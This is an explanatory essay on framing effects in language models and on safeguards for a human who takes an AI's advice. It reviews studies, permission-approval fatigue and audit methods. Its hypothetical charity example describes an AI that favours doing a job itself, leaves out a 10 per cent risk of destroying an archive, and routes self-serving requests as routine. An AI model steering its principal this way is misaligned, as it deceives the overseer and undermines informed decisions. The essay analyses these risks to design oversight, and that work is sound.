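A model can change a document's framing just by summarising it. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* and later studies show that models react to framing in their input. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), which examines the changes that summaries introduce, cites earlier work in which experts accepted models' suggestions with little revision. A slant in a summary could therefore reach the final decision unchanged.

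In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), three language models answered a version of the disease problem. Each chose one programme when the wording was positive and the other when it was negative. A few months later, an updated version of one model, Google's Bard, chose the same programme under both wordings.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a larger scale, with 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a person is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 per cent chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 per cent chance of no such outcome. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered yes, no or uncertain.

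The two wordings produced different answers in 32.4 per cent of cases, but a direct switch between yes and no in only 0.63 per cent. In about 92 per cent of the changes, the loss wording moved the model from uncertain to no or from yes to uncertain. The rate of change ranged from 21.6 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven, so newer models may behave differently again. Random variation explains little of the difference between wordings. In a smaller test with three of the models, answers differed 7 per cent of the time when the researchers repeated a wording and 34 per cent when they switched to the other.

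The way a model's input is framed can also affect how its advice sounds to people. Three raters compared 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced them. On five-point scales, they rated responses to the loss wording higher for how risky they made the action seem (3.51 against 3.24) and how firmly they guided the user (3.55 against 3.23), but not significantly higher for certainty. The differences are small, and the raters, who had computer-science backgrounds, were judging texts rather than making decisions. Still, the results suggest that an AI that reads about a 40 per cent failure rate may write the director a more discouraging message than one that reads about a 60 per cent success rate.

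An AI's message can also slant a choice without gain and loss wording. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote dilemmas about morality, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicting social roles. The new versions highlighted a value such as care for others, stressed short-term or long-term consequences, or described an option more vividly. The researchers counted how often three small models changed their choice, and compared this with the effect of paraphrases that had no deliberate slant. The table averages the results over the three models.

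| Type of rewriting | Choices changed by the framed version | Choices changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights a value | 41% | 20% |
| Stresses the short or long term | 30% | 20% |
| Adds vivid detail | 13% | 15% |

Vivid detail made no more difference than an ordinary paraphrase. The paper's headline figure, an average of 28.6 per cent of choices changed, matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B. The other two models averaged 21.9 and 32.3 per cent. All three figures overstate the effect of framing, because any rewording changes some answers. Hwang and colleagues also designed the frames to favour the option the model had not originally chosen, which makes changes more likely than they would be with everyday messages.

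A frame can affect a model even when its choice stays the same. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a model that returns a choice and probabilities instead of text. In a classic problem with a sure option and a gamble, loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by 34.3 percentage points, but Jev chose the sure option in 97 per cent of responses, compared with 100 per cent after gain wording. In an edited version of the problem, loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 10.7 points, and Jev chose the sure option every time. They tested each version hundreds of times, so the figures are precise for these two problems but may not apply to others.

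Such a shift could determine whether the AI consults its principal at all. In the original problem, Jev's confidence was about 90 per cent after gain wording and between 16 and 25 per cent after loss wording. If the charity let a system like this act alone whenever its confidence was above 80 per cent, the system would decide alone after gain wording and ask the director after loss wording.

### Can a model remove a frame it has picked up?

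Telling a model to ignore framing has had mixed results. When Zhang and colleagues told three models to work out both probabilities before giving advice, the share of answers that changed with the frame fell from 34.2 to 22.8 per cent. But when Hwang and colleagues told their models to evaluate the options objectively, the share rose from 22–32 per cent to 51–53 per cent. Two random answers to a question with two options differ half the time, so the instruction may have made the models answer more randomly rather than made them more sensitive to frames. Asking Hwang's models to reason before answering also made their answers change more often.

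Rewriting the input worked better. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each one-sided probability with a sentence giving the probabilities of both the positive and negative outcomes, only 6.7 per cent of answers differed between the gain and loss versions. This was almost bound to happen, because the two versions had become the same sentence, and the remaining differences are about what one would expect from giving a model the same prompt twice. The result doesn't show that the advice became neutral, since the shared sentence always put the positive outcome first. It still suggests a useful routine, in which software adds "20 per cent fail" to a supplier's claim that 80 per cent of repairs succeed before the charity's AI considers it.

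Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, have the model do the rewriting. Their concern is social bias. A model might respond differently to the stereotype that men are more rational than women when a user words it as "women are more emotional than men". The method, called DeFrame, has four steps:

1. The model answers the question as the user wrote it.
2. It identifies whether the question's framing is positive or negative, and rewrites the question with the opposite framing.
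3. It uses both questions to write a short guideline for answering them fairly and consistently.
4. It revises its first answer to follow the guideline.

If the charity's AI adapted this method, it would draft one message about the records saved and another about the records lost, work out what a fair message needs to include, and then revise the first draft.

Lim and colleagues tested DeFrame with eight small models on BBQ, a benchmark of short scenarios about social groups. They used scenarios that don't contain enough information to answer the question, so the correct answer is always "unknown" and choosing a group may reveal a stereotype. They defined framing disparity as a model's bias score on positively worded questions minus its score on negatively worded ones. DeFrame reduced the size of this disparity by 92 per cent on average, and the overall bias score by 93 per cent.

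Some results were much weaker. For Llama 3.1 8B, the disparity fell from 12.3 to 0.2 on questions about disability, but only from 3.9 to 2.5 on questions about gender. On another benchmark, which measures how often models respond harmfully to open-ended prompts, the same model's disparity fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

These results don't show that DeFrame would improve human decisions, because the researchers measured only the models' answers. DeFrame makes a model less sensitive to how a question is worded, but the director could still be swayed by how the model words its question to her. A model could prefer Plan A under both descriptions and still tell her only about the records that plan would save. A benchmark where "unknown" is always correct also rewards a model for declining to choose, but the director will lose the archive if she doesn't choose. A better test would give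 some principals the AI's first draft and others its revision, then compare the framing effect and how well people understood the options in each group.

Making a model more consistent can also make it less accurate. Hwang and colleagues' method, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt, reduced the number of changed choices in all three models they tested. But on the dilemmas about social roles, it lowered one model's accuracy by 18.8 percentage points when the text highlighted a value. The researchers suggest that the method may have pushed the model towards general values when the task called for weighing specific obligations.

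### Two descriptions that favour the same option

An AI that gains from the answer may have no reason to use these methods honestly, so someone else needs to check its descriptions. This is easy when the check is arithmetic. A spreadsheet can confirm that if 85 per cent of students pass a test and the rest fail, 15 per cent fail. Zhang and colleagues used software to check that the two probabilities in each pair added up to 100 per cent. But even this simple kind of equivalence needed some human judgment, so two people reviewed all 240 scenarios to make sure that both numbers referred to the same outcome and that neither version added other cues, such as making the consequences sound more severe.

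Checking is much harder when only the AI knows the consequences. Suppose the charity later has to move its 9,000 records to a new array. Either the AI or an outside firm can do the work, and the AI's training has inclined it to do jobs itself. The AI knows the following facts, but the director doesn't.

| | AI moves the records | Firm moves the records |
|---|---|---|
| Days without access | 2 | 10 |
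| Cost | £0 | £3,000 |
| Chance of destroying all 9,000 records | 10% | 2% |

The AI could describe the choice in terms of gains:

> If I move the archive, readers will have access on 28 of the next 30 days, and the charity will keep the £3,000 in its moving budget. If the firm does it, readers will have access on 20 days, and the charity will keep none of the budget.

It could then describe the same choice in terms of losses:

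> If I move the archive, readers will lose access on 2 of the next 30 days, and the charity will spend none of its £3,000 moving budget. If the firm does it, readers will lose access on 10 days, and the charity will spend the whole budget.

Every figure is true, and the two descriptions are equivalent. Both make the AI look better because they leave out the risk of destroying the archive. Hiring the firm would save 720 more records on average (8 per cent of 9,000), but it would cost about £4 each and mean eight more days without access. The director might well consider that worthwhile, but these messages give her every reason to choose the AI both times, and her consistent answer would look like a settled preference.

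A checker therefore has to compare the two descriptions with the facts as well as with each other, and the facts need to come from a source other than the AI. If the AI prepared the table, it could leave out the last row there too.

### Who should write and check the question?

Zhang, Hwang, Lim, Imperatrice and their colleagues did not test an AI that gains from a human's answer, so their studies provide only indirect evidence about the following safeguards.

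The charity could give the table to a separate writer who doesn't know which option the AI prefers. That writer can't deliberately favour the AI's choice but may still frame the options by accident. The AI's notes could also reveal its preference, for instance if they describe its own plan warmly and at length but the firm's in one dry sentence. A second model may be a poor choice of writer if it has to work from such notes, since highlighting a value changed models' choices twice as often as a paraphrase did in experiments by Hwang and colleagues. Using the same rows for both options leaves less room for hints, but the writer still can't restore a row that the AI has removed. Zhang and colleagues kept their raters blind in a similar way but had no informed raters for comparison, so their study doesn't show how much blinding helps.

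Another safeguard is to have a model from a different developer write or check the question. It shouldn't share an incentive that comes from the first developer's training, as a second copy of the same model probably would, but it may share other weaknesses. All seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested rated actions as riskier, on average, after loss wording. If two models each miss 30 per cent of slanted questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9 per cent. If both miss the same questions, the figure stays at 30 per cent. Hwang and colleagues used models from three developers to write the versions that highlighted a value, because they were concerned that one model's bias could distort the texts. They did not measure whether this helped. The charity should also make sure that the second developer has no interest in the decision, such as a stake in the firm.

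Back-translation can reveal what a question leaves out. Translators use it to check a translation by having a colleague translate it back into the original language. Here, a person or model who has seen only the question would try to fill in an empty copy of the table. In the example, the row about destroying the records would stay blank, showing the charity that the question had omitted it. The method is less useful for detecting ordinary framing, because someone who reads that Plan A saves 3,000 of 9,000 records can work out that it loses 6,000 and complete the table even though the question was one-sided.

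The charity could test the wording for slant by asking people who read the question to guess which option the AI prefers. They might guess correctly just because one option is clearly better, so a second group should guess after seeing only the table. If the first group guesses correctly more often, something in the message reveals the AI's preference.

The closest evidence on back-translation comes from Hwang and colleagues' check of their rewritten texts. A model compared each text with the original and rated how well it preserved the facts. Its ratings correlated at 0.62 with human ratings, the weakest agreement among the four qualities it judged. A text could also pass with one or two peripheral details added or removed. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but an AI biased towards moving the archive might treat a 10 per cent risk of destroying it as peripheral. The researchers did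 not test whether a reader could reconstruct the original facts from the rewritten text alone.

The charity could also keep a record of its AI's questions and have an outsider audit them. Suppose the auditor finds that 100 questions left out 40 important facts, and that 30 of these omissions made the option that benefited the AI look better. If each omission had been equally likely to make that option look better or worse, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur in about one audit in 450. The auditor would need independent information about the options, because an omission doesn't show up in the question.

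An auditor could also test for steering before a pattern emerges, by giving the AI the same table several times, changing only which option benefits it, and comparing the messages it writes. They should also repeat each version unchanged, because the models tested by Zhang and colleagues sometimes gave different answers to identical prompts. If the messages consistently favour whichever option benefits the AI, the charity has good evidence of steering, though the test can miss it if the AI recognises that it is being tested. None of these studies tried either kind of audit on questions for a human principal. An audit of past questions also can't undo a decision that has already destroyed the archive, so it is most useful when a principal consults the same AI regularly and can stop it from writing questions about work it could do itself.

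## Which techniques cost more attention than they are worth?

Outside writers and auditors cost a charity money, but most of the other safeguards take up its director's attention. Asking a question in both frames adds only a few words, while asking it a second time or bringing in an adviser adds much more. Some people who worked with an AI devil's advocate thought it wasted their energy. A technique that improves one answer can still do harm overall if it leaves the director too rushed for the next question, or so tired of questions that she stops reading them.

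### How researchers measure the effort

The simplest measure of cognitive load is how long a decision takes. Researchers can also give people a second task, such as remembering a string of digits, and see how much worse they do it while deciding. Many researchers measure self-rated effort with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six ratings, including mental demand and frustration. Drop-out is a cruder measure of load. In *How to Best Convey Information About Intensive/Comfort Care to the Family Members* (Gong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), discussed below, 41 of the 613 people recruited did not finish the questionnaires.

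Each measure can mislead. A quick answer may mean the question was easy or that nobody read it, and the average effort rating leaves out people who found the task unbearable. It helps to measure the quality of the decisions at the same time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) did this with 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an AI agent, half of which broke an instruction the user had given earlier. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained the raw invoices. Twenty people used each of four screens.

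| What the screen showed | Median time | Effort (NASA-TLX) | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 24.2% | 85.8% |

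People with the full log took more than twice as long as people with the short description, but approved far fewer harmful actions. The last screen stated in one place what the action would do, given the earlier steps, and pointed to the evidence, without adding any facts. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log and approved fewer harmful actions. Chance could explain the difference in approvals, though, and Hossain and colleagues had not fixed their analysis in advance. An AI that wants to save its principal time should therefore try reorganising a message before removing facts.

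### Hurry makes framing worse

Kreiner and Gamliel (2023), in *The Effect of Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off on Attribute-Framing Bias*, encouraged people in three experiments to answer either quickly or accurately. When people hurried, their ratings differed more between favourable and unfavourable descriptions of the same thing. The researchers explain this with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember both the gist of a description ("mostly good") and its exact figures. The gist produces the framing bias, while the figures keep ratings in line with the size of the numbers. How much people rely on each depends on the task's demands, including speed.

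A director under no time pressure may still lack attention for a decision because they are trying to remember figures from another meeting. In Thomas and Millar's gambling experiment, recalling the starting sums may have distracted people in the same way.

If hurrying enlarges framing effects, a slow safeguard can increase them overall. Suppose the director answers 40 questions a day, with a gap of 20 points between the gain and loss frames on each. A long procedure cuts the gap to 10 points on four questions, but she then rushes the other 36, where it grows to 25. The average gap rises to 23.5 points. She may still be better off if those four decisions matter more than the rest, but not if the AI picked them at random.

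### Extra material that did not improve decisions

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written analysis helps people judge a recommendation. Participants predicted either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A statistical model gave them a recommendation, which was right 76 per cent of the time for income and 62 per cent for reoffending. Some participants also read GPT-4's explanation of how each fact about the person might have led to that recommendation, either all at once or one fact at a time.

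Neither version significantly changed accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance among the 284 participants. Li and colleagues suggest that reading seven or eight explanations at once was a burden, but they didn't measure it. The content of the explanations may also have contributed, because GPT-4 had to explain the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so people read more without getting an independent check.

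In a later experiment, people made significantly more accurate decisions when an algorithm chose which explanations to show them than when the explanations came in random order. They also read fewer explanations per decision, about three on income and 2.5 on reoffending, compared with almost five in random order. The advantage remained when the researchers showed both groups the same number, so choosing the right explanations mattered more than showing fewer.

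In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three additions to a language model's advice in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered a question alone, saw the model's advice and answered again. One addition was a sentence telling them to verify the information. Another highlighted words the model was uncertain about. The third forced people to reflect by giving them the reasoning and leaving them to work out the answer it supported. The table shows what people did on difficult logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer. By design, the advice was wrong about as often as it was right.

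| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left for the reader to work out | 58% | 63% |

In the logic task, highlighting and forced reflection significantly reduced over-reliance. People also seemed to follow correct advice less often, though chance could explain those drops. In a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, forced reflection clearly reduced the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice, from 91 to 67 per cent. Forced reflection also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to the time they had spent on the question. People found the advice less helpful with any of the three additions.

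As with the AI devil's advocate, this trade gets worse as the advice gets better. If the advice is right in half of the disagreements, the logic figures imply that people choose correctly 55 per cent of the time with ordinary advice and 57 per cent with highlighting. If it is right in nine out of ten, those rates become 64 and 53 per cent.

The one-sentence reminder was the only addition that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and only in the logic task. It also took the least extra time. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed reminder. Each participant answered only four questions, so the reminder may work less well for a principal who sees it 40 times a day.

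### When a longer explanation is worth reading

Some decisions need background that takes time to absorb. Gong and colleagues asked hospital patients and relatives in Beijing to imagine a birth at 23 weeks of pregnancy and choose between intensive care and comfort care, in which staff keep the baby warm and comfortable until it dies. Half read how many infants survive, and the other half how many die. Everyone answered after a brief description of the treatments and again after a detailed one, with the figures given once per 100 infants and once per 77,000. The table shows how many chose intensive care.

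| Description and figures | Death frame | Survival frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, per 100 | 90.7% | 94.7% | 4.0 points |
| Brief, per 77,000 | 87.7% | 94.6% | 6.9 points |
| Detailed, per 100 | 81.4% | 81.8% | 0.4 points |
| Detailed, per 77,000 | 77.6% | 83.7% | 6.1 points |

Only the gap of 6.9 points was statistically significant, and Gong and colleagues conclude that detailed information can reduce framing bias. Their figures support this only weakly. The corresponding gap after the detailed description was nearly as large, at 6.1 points, and lost significance mainly because opinion had become more divided, which widens the margin of error. The printed figures per 77,000 are also inconsistent. The death frame mentions 770 survivors with severe disabilities, while the survival frame implies 7,700. If participants saw those numbers, the two descriptions weren't equivalent.

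The detail did reduce support for intensive care, by between 9 and 13 points in every comparison, so it probably told people something that mattered to them. This is a good reason to include such background even when the framing effect remains. But detail can also steer a choice. The researchers suggest that a full description of comfort care may have made it seem more like a treatment and less like giving up.

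### What people do with frequent approval requests

The best evidence on how people respond to constant questions comes from users of AI agents that write software or manage files, which ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. A careful user would approve just as many if 97 per cent of the requests were harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

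A better test is to plant a harmful request. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic published these figures to argue for an automated check that replaces most requests, so the figures need independent confirmation.

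In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride or deleting a file. Those asked to approve or reject each action took 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action. They approved 40 per cent of the seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

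Outside experiments too, many people eventually stop answering. Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave too little information for the user to judge it. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with its agent start with permission requests switched off.

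People can approve fewer steps without paying less attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. People also examine larger questions more closely. The users who refused 3 per cent of permission requests rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, although a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command.

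### A budget for 40 questions a day

Suppose the charity's AI consults the director 40 times a day and each ordinary question takes her one minute. Assume that describing both frames adds 10 seconds, asking again in the opposite frame adds 45 seconds, and reading two short cases from opposing advisers adds two minutes to a both-frames question. The last column assumes that four questions use the longer procedure and the other 36 are both-frames questions.

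| Procedure | Time per question | Used for all 40 | Used for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1 min | 40 min | – |
| Both-frames question | 1 min 10 s | 47 min | – |
| Asked twice, once in each frame | 1 min 45 s | 70 min | 49 min |
| Both frames and opposing advisers | 3 min 10 s | 127 min | 55 min |

Using advisers for every question would take more than two hours of her day, 87 minutes more than ordinary questions would. Over 220 working days, the extra time would add up to about 320 hours, or 40 eight-hour days. Using advisers for only four questions would add 15 minutes a day. These totals leave out the time she needs to return to her other work after each interruption.

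Dividing the extra time a technique takes by the chance that it corrects a wrong answer gives the time spent per correction. If a second asking corrects one answer in 20, each correction takes 15 minutes. If the two advisers also correct one in 20, each correction takes 40 minutes. Accepting the mistake takes less time when the AI has filed a document in the wrong folder and can move it back in a minute, but 40 minutes is well worth spending when a wrong answer would destroy 9,000 records.

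The same calculation shows why results from an experiment may not carry over to ordinary work. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the best screen took 17 seconds longer per action than the short description and reduced approvals of harmful actions by 31 percentage points. Half of the actions were harmful, so preventing each harmful approval took less than two minutes of extra time. If only one action in 100 were harmful, it would take about an hour and a half.

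### Who decides which questions get the extra time?

An AI that sorts the questions can steer the director even if it words every question neutrally. If its training inclined it to do jobs itself, it could list moving the archive as routine maintenance, which would get a one-minute approval, and send the outside firm's offer to two advisers. It could also put an important request after many trivial ones, when she is least likely to read it closely.

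In experiments by Li and colleagues, an algorithm improved people's decisions by selecting which explanations they saw. It estimated the best decision, then chose the explanations most likely to lead each person to it. When that decision matched the original recommendation, about two-thirds of the first explanations shown supported the recommendation. When it didn't, only 5 per cent did so for income and 23 per cent for reoffending. The researchers warn that somebody with a different target could use the same method to manipulate people.

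The director could write the rules herself, but in Yan's study people who did this blocked fewer excessive actions than people who decided on each action individually. They set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and they chose "ask" 81 per cent of the time. They then approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions that came to them, and blocked about 40 per cent of all such actions, compared with 60 per cent in the other group. The gap in approvals is hard to interpret, because people who chose "never" didn't see those requests. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the rule-writing group. Still, an "ask" rule postpones the decision until a moment when the director may be busy.

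Her rules should therefore specify how the AI must ask. She could require both frames and opposing advisers before it deletes the only copy of anything, spends more than £1,000 or makes a commitment that the charity can't cancel. Yan didn't test such rules. The spending limit would need to apply to running totals, or the AI could split a £5,000 purchase into six small ones. The rules also shouldn't relax automatically when she keeps saying yes. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

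Software outside the AI's control should apply the rules wherever possible. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents that work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, and interrupt the user only when an action would cross its boundary, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether the action is important. But a fixed boundary can miss harm that builds up over several steps, as in the invoice case, where the auditor was an approved recipient and the agent had permission to send files.

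Some important decisions will still pass as routine, so the charity should check a random sample. Software could pick one in 20 of the questions that got only the short treatment for the chair of trustees to judge whether they deserved more. If the AI misfiled two important decisions a week, the chance of catching at least one within 20 weeks would be 87 per cent. Like an audit of the AI's wording, this check needs independent information and often comes too late to change the decision. The charity can't rely on the sample for irreversible decisions. Those need rules strict enough to send some harmless questions through the slow procedure too.
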